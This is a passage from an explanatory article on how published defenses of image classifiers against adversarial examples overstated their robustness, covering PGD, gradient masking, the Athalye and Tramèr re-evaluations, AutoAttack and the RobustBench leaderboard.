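# RobustBench, AutoAttack and the overstated robustness of published defenses

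## What a robustness claim says and how a weak attack inflates it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. From about 2017, researchers published many defenses for image classifiers, which are training methods or added components meant to make a classifier resist such inputs. Most of the robustness figures that others later rechecked were too high. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on 49 published models. They got a lower figure than the original paper for 48 of them, and for 13 the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

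Croce and Hein mostly tested the original models, which they downloaded or got from the authors, so the gap comes largely from the attacks. Such a gap can arise without cheating, because the usual way of measuring robustness gives too high a figure whenever the attack is weak, and the figure alone doesn't show how strong the attack was.

### What the figure measures

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and the allowed changes to the input. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. In most of this work, the attacker's goal is to cause any wrong answer. The attacker usually also has full access to the model, including its parameters, which makes the attack white-box; a black-box attack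 uses only the model's outputs. Assuming white-box access follows an old rule of computer security that a system should stay safe even when its design is public.

The most common limit on the allowed changes uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Image files store each color value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change any number of values, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colors, so the attacker can adjust 3,072 values. The budget has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. At ε = 0.5, an attacker could turn any picture solid gray, and no classifier could do better than guess.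 Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is a poor match for real attackers, but argue that a model that fails here will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

Papers then report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the public leaderboard of that name, define it, is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. For a model $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$:

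$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\{\, i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\}\Big|$$

Measuring clean accuracy takes one run of the model per image, but robust accuracy depends on how the model classifies every point in a 3,072-dimensional box around each image. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and exact methods do not scale to networks of useful size.

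Researchers estimate robustness by attacking the model. If an attack finds an allowed change to an image that produces a wrong answer, the model is not robust on that image. If the attack finds nothing, either no such change exists or the attack missed it, and the evaluator cannot tell which. Evaluators count the image as robust in both cases, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A better attack can only lower the measured figure.

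Certified methods prove, for particular images, that no allowed change can alter the network's decision. This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, though often a very loose one unless the network was trained with the proof in mind. In a good case, the lower bound nearly meets the upper bound from an attack. For one network trained this way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein give a certified lower bound of 93.32% and an attack result of 93.96%, so the 96.38% in the network's own paper was at least 2.4 points too high.

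### How the standard attack searches

Most of the inflated figures came from some version of projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard white-box attack. PGD needs a loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network. PGD leaves the network alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture:

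1. Start from the original image or, better, from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each of the 3,072 values, this tells the attacker whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Under the ℓ∞ norm only the sign of the gradient matters here, and its size plays no part.
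4. Put any value that has left its allowed band back on the nearest edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the model's answer has changed.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and $L$ for the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big)$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. A color value that starts at 120 can end between 112 and 128. Four upward steps take it to 128, and the projection holds it there if the gradient keeps pointing up.

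The same paper used the attack in a defense called adversarial training. PGD alters each batch of images during training, and the network learns from the altered images with their correct labels. Formally, training seeks parameters θ that solve $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)]$, where PGD approximates the inner maximum. Compared with ordinary training of the same architecture, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3%. But in 2020 Croce and Hein still described it as one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated, and other defenses are usually compared with it.

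PGD is a local search, and one way it can fail is by stopping too early. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. Testing with only the one-step attack would have made the network look about ten points more robust than the 20-step result. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps to check that the result no longer changes. At a budget of 8/255, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although they cite a case that took a million.

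Extra steps do not help much if the step size is wrong. Ten steps of 0.5 cover a distance of only 5, so they cannot reach the edge of a budget that allows changes of 8 in either direction. Very large steps jump from edge to edge and can miss what lies between. The right size also depends on the model. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD with several fixed step sizes. On an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, the largest step, twice the budget, was the least effective and left accuracy at 46.46%, compared with 44.83% for a step of a quarter of the budget. On a 2019 defense by Zhang and Wang, the largest step was the most effective, leaving accuracy at 57.31%, compared with 67.38% for the smallest. AutoAttack lowered that model's accuracy about 20 points further.

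### When the gradient stops helping

A worse problem is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients no longer lead attacks to adversarial examples that still exist. When this results from how a defense is built, researchers call it obfuscated gradients. Sometimes the loss becomes so rugged that PGD gets stuck on small bumps. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found this in a family of defenses that had looked strong under PGD's default settings. They recommended searching over those settings and using many random restarts. In other models the loss goes flat, and restarts may not help.

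The flat case is easy to work through by hand. A classifier first produces logits, one raw score $z_i$ per class, and then turns them into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If a model gives three classes the logits (2, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the three weights in the gradient are about −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights are large enough for PGD to use the gradient to push the first logit down and the others up.

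Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives (200, 100, 0). This doesn't change which score is largest for any image, so the model makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples and the same true robust accuracy. But the second class now has a probability of about $e^{-100}$, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 and its weight, $p_y - 1$, becomes exactly 0. The other weights are about 2⁻¹⁴⁴ or smaller, below the range that single precision normally covers, which ends near 2⁻¹²⁷, so they become 0 as well. (Some processors keep a few crude digits below that limit, but multiplying the logits by 200 instead of 100 removes those too.) Every term in the gradient is then zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it could have coped with a tiny gradient, but a zero gradient gives it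 no direction to move in. The image stays where it started however many steps the attack runs, and the evaluator records it as robust.

Real defenses have done nearly this. Defensive distillation, an early defense, trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, the temperature, and drops the division at test time. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner found that the defense raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482 at a temperature of 100. When they corrected for this effect, the distilled network was no more secure than an ordinary one. Gradients can also vanish without a defense that rescales the logits. The classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), trained on voting data, often put all their confidence in one of two classes, and some had zero gradients as a result.

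Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 model from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon, Haim and colleagues, 2019), which uses a training method that directly pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with a budget of 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 before computing the cross-entropy. Without division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Division alone made the attack effective again. On the full test set, cross-entropy PGD left a robust accuracy of 78.94%, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%, at every step size they tried, as expected if the attack barely changed the images. With a margin loss, which compares the logits directly and so avoids the exponentials, PGD reduced robust accuracy to about 40%.

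Atzmon and colleagues found the weakness themselves while revising their paper, and they reported both figures. Their comparison with other training methods, all using the same architecture and attacked with 20 steps of PGD, shows how much the results can depend on the choice of loss. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy PGD | Margin-loss PGD |
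|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 74.97% | 49.84% | 48.02% |
| TRADES | 79.52% | 53.49% | 51.22% |
| Boundary method of Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 79.74% | 43.17% |

The new method leads by 26 points when the attack uses cross-entropy but comes last of the three defenses when it uses the margin loss. Changing the loss moves the results for the two kinds of adversarial training by about two points, which is roughly what one would hope for when nothing is masking the gradient.

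Another available warning was that Square Attack, the black-box attack in AutoAttack, cut the same model's accuracy to 47.99% without using gradients. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more, so a white-box attack should never do worse. When one does, Carlini and colleagues treat it as strong evidence of gradient masking.

Rescaling has since become a standard fix. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) used a factor of 10 to lower the measured robustness of another published defense. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, showed that rounding error can swamp the useful part of the gradient before the gradient reaches zero. The maximum rounding error depends on the number format, while the useful part of the gradient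 shrinks as the model's confidence rises. Their attack divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, then multiplies the result by a constant they derive. With that constant set to 1, as in an earlier version of the method, (200, 100, 0) becomes (2, 1, 0) again.

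## Defenses broken one at a time, and the guidelines that followed

Rescaling the logits only helps when overconfidence hides the gradient, and other defenses lose the gradient for other reasons. For several years, researchers usually found out why by reading the paper, working out what might be stopping the attack, and building a new attack for that one defense.

### Nine defenses from one conference

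In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They excluded two defenses with certified guarantees and one that claimed only black-box robustness. The creators of one of the nine, a method for detecting adversarial examples, did not intend it as a defense. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly under the threat model in each original paper. They sorted the causes of obfuscated gradients into three types and proposed a way to overcome each.

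A gradient is shattered when it doesn't exist or is wrong, often because the defense includes a step that nobody can differentiate, such as JPEG compression. Many of these defenses clean up the image with a preprocessor $g$ and then pass it to an ordinary classifier $f$. The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defense forward and puts a smooth stand-in for the awkward step only into the gradient calculation. A preprocessor should leave an image looking much the same, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the simplest stand-in is to pretend that $g$ does nothing:

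$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

This gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps, but it still finds adversarial examples. Using the stand-in on the forward pass too was much less effective or didn't work at all.

Defenses that make random choices at test time produce stochastic gradients, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages the gradient over several draws $t$ before each step, which works because $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_t f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t \nabla f(t(x))$. One of the nine defenses randomly resized and padded each image. Its creators had attacked it using a small set of fixed patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to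 0%.

When a defense runs a long loop on each image before classifying it, differentiating through the loop is like differentiating through an extremely deep network, and the gradients vanish or explode. Reparameterization avoids differentiating through the loop. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the loop $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and then searches over $z$.

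In practice the attacks relied mostly on BPDA, even against the defenses with loops. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues used reparameterization to show that this network can produce adversarial examples, so a perfect version of the defense would fail. The real version searches imperfectly and replaced those examples with different images, which stopped the attack. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of images, which is why they count this defense as only partly broken.

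| Defense | What it does | Gradient problem | Attack used | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Recodes each color value as bits | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distance from neighbors | Shattered | High-confidence examples | 5% |
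| Stochastic activation pruning | Drops neurons at random | Stochastic | Averaged gradients | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the size and position of the image | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward a more probable one | Vanishing | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | Vanishing | BPDA | 55% |

These results are for the defenses without adversarial training, and the rows are not comparable because they come from three datasets. The two defenses outside the table were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness of either below what was claimed.

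### How thermometer encoding failed

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) reported raising the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. Their defense turns each color value into a row of bits, like the marks on a thermometer. With $l$ levels, bit $k$ is 1 if the value is above $k/l$ and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and the code stays the same until the value passes 0.7, when the seventh bit flips. The idea was that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too linearly, and that these jumps would make them less linear. But the encoding is flat between jumps, so ordinary PGD gets no gradient from it.

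Buckman and colleagues therefore built their own attack for the encoded inputs. At a budget of 0.031, the model with encoding alone kept 50% accuracy against it, and the model with both encoding and adversarial training kept about 80%. They also tried a transfer attack, in which the attacker creates adversarial examples on one model and uses them against another. Examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network cut the second model's accuracy to 67%. This was 13 points lower than under the white-box attack, which had full access to the defended model, so the white-box attack must have been missing adversarial examples.

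To apply BPDA, Athalye and colleagues kept the bits on the forward pass and replaced each one on the backward pass with a ramp, $\min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$. For a pixel value of 0.66, the ten ramps give 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Unlike the bits, the positive entries change whenever the pixel value does, so PGD has a gradient to follow. The new attack cut accuracy from 50% to 0% for the model with the encoding alone, and from 80% to 30% for the adversarially trained version.

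Adversarial training without the encoding keeps roughly 50% accuracy at the same perturbation budget, so the encoding made the model worse. Athalye and colleagues blame the weak attack used in training, because learning from the adversarial examples it could find did not prepare the network for stronger attacks.

### Warning signs, and a mistake by the attackers

Athalye and colleagues listed five kinds of behavior that suggest gradient masking:

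1. One-step attacks do better than iterative attacks.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
3. An attack with no limit on the changes still doesn't succeed on every image.
4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack misses.
5. A larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

An attacker with more steps, more information or a larger perturbation limit should never do worse, so a worse result points to a fault in the attack. In the original tests of thermometer encoding, attackers with more information did worse.

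Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but others began to use it as a test for defenses to pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that did so. They retested a defense from one of these papers, parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside the network. It had shown none of the five signs. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained network without the noise kept 50.94% accuracy under 10-step PGD. Adding noise to the weights raised this to 60.60%. When the attack used EOT with 25 draws, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. The result was the same in all 16 combinations of noise, network and budget tested using PGD with EOT. The absence of all five signs therefore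 does not prove that a defense is robust, although the presence of any one is good evidence of a problem.

The 2018 study tested its attack on stochastic activation pruning against a faulty re-implementation of the defense. The defense averages its output over many random runs, but Carlini left out this averaging and then had to double a setting to keep clean accuracy near 83%. He and Dhillon, one of the defense's creators, corrected the record in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). They report that the published attack fails on the correct version, whose accuracy stays at the level given in the original paper. They then tried a new attack that ran the correct defense forward but took gradients from the network without pruning. It cut accuracy to 0.1%, so the defense was as weak as the 2018 study had concluded. Dhillon and Carlini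 say nobody would have found the error if the code for both papers had not been public.

### The 2019 guidelines

In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines whose main requests included releasing code and trained models. Re-implementing the ICLR 2018 defenses had taken five times as long as testing them. The guidelines also ask researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Once the defense is finished, its creators should try as hard as they can to break it. A proper test needs an adaptive attack, one designed against that particular defense. Running existing attacks with default settings isn't enough, because their designers tuned them against earlier defenses.

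Most of the document is a checklist. Carlini and colleagues included each item because they knew of broken defenses whose flaws it would have revealed. Among the items are these:

- Don't test only with the attack used in training. A network can learn to resist that one attack, for example by masking the gradients it needs, and remain open to others.
- If the defense is random, fix the random choices and attack again. If the attack still fails, randomness is not what stopped it, and the attack itself probably has a fault.
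- Take out the parts that are supposed to provide robustness and attack what remains. If the model still looks robust, some other part is interfering with the attack.
- Plot accuracy against the budget, and extend the plot until accuracy reaches zero. With enough room the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so a curve that never gets there shows that the attack is failing.
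- Count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images. Reported separately, each leaves 50% accuracy, but together they leave none.

Carlini and colleagues describe the items on their list as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defense could satisfy all of them, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses then known, did not. Carlini and colleagues ask readers to consider how each item applies to the defense being evaluated rather than follow the list mechanically.

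Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) write in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that researchers mostly neglected the guidelines because they are hard to apply. They cite 13 defenses that they say appeared after the guidelines and still had overstated robustness, although at least one dates from 2018. The people who broke those defenses saw more progress than Pintor and colleagues did.

### Thirteen more defenses

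In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defenses were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, one third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. The last figure may be too high, since they say three of the 13 defenses they studied lacked an explicit analysis of adaptive attacks. They broke all 13, and the teams behind 12 of them confirmed the results.

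Each defense had appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading conferences. Tramèr and colleagues picked defenses that illustrated different ideas, and kept only one when they expected two to fail in the same way. They published results for every defense on their initial list.

The 2018 study had needed new techniques, but existing ones were enough here. One defense trained several networks to disagree with each other and reported 48.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, against attacks of only 10 steps. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating PGD from new starting points and adding a different published attack brought accuracy to 0%. Other defenses lost less accuracy. One that blends each input with other images before classifying it fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% its network scored without the blending.

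A defense from NeurIPS 2019 shows how careful researchers could still go wrong. In an ordinary classifier, the ideal output for each class is a 1 in that class's place and 0 everywhere else, so the patterns for any two classes differ in two places. Verma and Swami's *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* gives each class a longer codeword instead, using a method that engineers use to send messages over noisy lines. The codewords are chosen so that, with 16 bits, any two differ in eight places. Several networks each predict a few of the bits, and the defense picks the class whose codeword fits best. An attacker has to disturb many bits at once to change the answer.

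Verma and Swami wrote that virtually all earlier defenses that resisted white-box attacks had relied on gradient masking. They plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget, as the guidelines recommend, and took the rapid fall in accuracy as evidence that their own defense did not mask gradients. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives about 10% with ten classes. The reviewers' summary from NeurIPS (2019) called the results "very promising".

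Tramèr and colleagues found a likely cause in the code. Each network ended in a sigmoid, a function that maps any score to the range from 0 to 1. The code then took a logarithm, applied the usual conversion to probabilities, and took another logarithm to compute the loss. This sequence is numerically unstable, and they suspected it was ruining the gradients. They attacked the model without the sigmoids and the first logarithm, and used a margin loss in place of cross-entropy. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. It fell below 5% when they aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, from five random starting points each, and accepted any adversarial example found along the way.

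An attack can make a model look more robust than it is if it discards successful examples found during the search. Pintor and colleagues discovered that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image of the search, even if an earlier one had already fooled the model. They proposed six automatic checks for such faults, including attacks that stop too early.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found a way to test an attack without building a better one. They replace a defended network's last layer with a new one that has only two classes, and train that layer to separate slightly altered copies of an image from copies altered by the full budget. If the training succeeds, the new network is certain to have adversarial examples within the budget, and a competent attack should find one.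 For 11 of the 13 published defenses they examined, the original attack failed this test. Others had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two with stronger attacks.

### From single cases to a rate

A successful attack is strong evidence against the defense it targets. The attacker can share the altered images, and anyone with the same model can check that the changes stay within the budget and that the model misclassifies the images. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a defense works. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the figures for adversarial training, but this shows only that they found no better attack.

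It is harder to tell from these cases how common false claims were. The seven out of nine at ICLR 2018 is the closest to a rate, because Athalye and colleagues took a whole category of papers from one conference, but nine papers is a small sample. The 13 out of 13 in 2020 can't be used as a rate, because Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses for what each could teach and left out those that resembled one another. There was little other evidence. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that one paper re-evaluated defenses for every ten that proposed them, so outside researchers had probably never tried to break many of the published defenses.

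## One fixed set of attacks run on about 50 published models

By 2020 some papers had tried to follow the 2019 guidelines and still overestimated how robust their defenses were. Croce and Hein blamed the lack of a reliable automatic test, which meant that every evaluation depended on someone choosing good settings for each new defense. AutoAttack removes that choice by running four attacks with the same settings for every model and dataset. Croce and Hein presented it as the minimum test that any new defense should face, not as the strongest possible attack.

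### A PGD that sets its own step size

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its loss tends to level off after a few steps. Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget and halves it when progress stalls. At a budget of 8/255, the first step is 16/255, enough to move a color value across its entire allowed range.

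The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so it has a long time to explore before it starts refining. At each checkpoint it halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. For the first 22 steps, that means fewer than 17.
2. The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

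The second condition catches searches that cycle without making progress. For example, a search that repeats three small rises and one large fall would pass the first condition.

After halving the step size, Auto-PGD restarts from the altered image with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps search a smaller area, so it makes sense to start from the best image found. The attack also uses momentum, adding 75% of the newly computed step to 25% of the previous move.

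Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models, giving every attack the same number of steps and restarts. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, even though the best version differed from model to model. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, where PGD did best with the largest step. They suggest that such large jumps amount to a random search, which suits a model whose gradients are misleading.

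### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

A good step size is no use if the gradient is zero, as it can be when a model's logits are large and the attack uses cross-entropy. One version of Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy anyway. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, loss:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{z_w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $z_w$ is the largest logit of any wrong class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. If the logits are (2, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, the loss is (1 − 2)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives (100 − 200)/(200 − 0), which is still −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model classifies the input correctly and becomes positive when it is wrong. For example, if the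 attack changes the logits to (1.4, 1.6, 0), the loss is 0.125.

The older margin loss is the same expression without the denominator, so rescaling changes it from −1 to −100. Attacks using it usually work despite rescaling, but Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could make them fail. In their comparison, attacks using the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using the DLR loss on the same model, and never more than 5 points lower.

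AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss, which pushes the image toward one chosen wrong class. The attack runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted form did better than the untargeted form in 35 of 36 cases, once by more than 12 points.

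### FAB, Square Attack and the combined score

The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, and uses the gradients of the logits to estimate where the boundary lies. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds fits within the budget. FAB also runs against nine target classes.

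Square Attack uses only the model's output scores. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to a misclassification, for up to 5,000 queries. It is usually weaker than the white-box attacks, but masked gradients don't affect it.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, as the 2019 guidelines advise, so a model's accuracy under the combined attacks is often lower than under any single one.

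### What the re-evaluation found

Croce and Hein collected models from 35 papers, most from leading conferences. Of the 49 models that make no random choices, they downloaded 42, got four from the authors and retrained three using the authors' code. Several research teams did not reply or could not supply a model, so this was not a random sample of the field, but it was far larger and more varied than the nine defenses from ICLR 2018.

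AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of all but one of the 49 models. Thirteen fell by more than 10 points, and eight of those fell by more than 30. The exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, for which AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, a difference of three test images. Qin and colleagues had used a version of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

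Six CIFAR-10 models, all attacked at a budget of about 8/255, show the range of results. The models by Mądry and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues use adversarial training or a close relative of it. Zhang and Xu trained on mixtures of images, a method they called adversarial interpolation. Pang and colleagues replaced the usual cross-entropy loss, and the model shown here had no adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues set all but the largest values in each layer to zero, so that small changes to the input make the output jump.

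| Model | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | −2.97 |
| Qin and colleagues | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% | +0.03 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | −3.00 |
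| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | −32.25 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | −33.90 |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | −31.40 |

The last two rows show why one attack is not enough. On the model by Pang and colleagues, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, so that attack alone would have made it look like one of the most robust CIFAR-10 models. With the DLR loss, the same search fooled the model on every image. On the model by Xiao and colleagues, FAB did not lower accuracy, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it more than any gradient-based attack. Across the 49 models, the targeted DLR attack was the most dependable, because it was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while each of the other three was at least 59 points behind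 on some model.

Most overestimates were much smaller than these. The median drop was 3.9 points, and 18 of the 49 models fell by between 2 and 5. The mean drop was 10.6 points because a minority fell much further. The small drops seem to come from searches that were slightly too weak. On the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, for instance, the three white-box attacks give results within half a point of each other, and the black-box attack does worse, as expected. On most of the models that collapsed, the results differ widely between attacks, which suggests gradient masking. A weak original test could also produce a collapse without such wide differences. For one model with a reported accuracy of 32.32%, each of the three white-box attacks reduced accuracy to below 9%.

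The collapses changed which defenses seemed worth building on. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, Zhang and Xu's had the highest reported figure, but it ranked 17th under AutoAttack, well below the 2018 adversarial training baseline of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04%. ICLR had rejected Zhang and Xu's paper, but ICCV, a leading computer vision conference, had accepted the paper behind the model with the second-highest reported figure, which fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Sixteen of the 25 models had reported figures above the baseline's, but only nine stayed above it under AutoAttack.

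Small errors could also reorder the better models. When competing methods differ by a point or two, a 4-point overestimate in one paper is enough to make the wrong method look best. Rice, Hendrycks and Alayrac, each with colleagues, had reported robust accuracies of 58%, 57.4% and 56.30%. AutoAttack gave 53.42%, 54.92% and 56.03%, which reversed the order.

### Randomized defenses

Croce and Hein also ran nine evaluations of randomized defenses, covering six models from three papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original figure in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven. The largest drop was from 47.6% to 9.92%. Six of the nine original figures are estimates, because the paper they come from gave its results at other perturbation budgets.

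These tests needed more human judgment than the others because Croce and Hein had to look at the defenses to make sensible choices about how to attack them. They averaged 20 gradients at each step, as in EOT, and for Square Attack they averaged the model's output over 20 runs. They left FAB out of the combined attack because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo the misclassification. For one family of models, they attacked the least random version and reused the resulting images on the other two.

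### From a single study to a standing test

RobustBench grew out of a leaderboard that Croce and Hein kept for AutoAttack. By 2021 Croce and colleagues had more than 120 evaluations on it, including some of resistance to ordinary image damage such as blur and fog. To measure robustness to attacks, the organizers run AutoAttack themselves, using the same test images and budgets for every model, instead of relying on the figures in the papers. Researchers who submit a defense must have a public paper and share the trained model with the organizers. They can get a temporary entry by running AutoAttack on their own, but it is labeled "unverified" and the organizers may remove it if they never receive the model.

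Repeating the test gives almost the same result. On one CIFAR-10 model, four runs with different random choices had a standard deviation of 0.016 percentage points, less than two images in 10,000. Each run took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor. Consistent results make comparisons fairer, but they are little evidence that the test is accurate, since an attack with a systematic weakness will miss the same images every time.

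AutoAttack is still the usual test. Even *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), which presents an attack built for one family of defenses, calls it the "de facto gold standard".

RobustBench does not accept every kind of defense. Its three exclusions correspond closely to the three types of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018:

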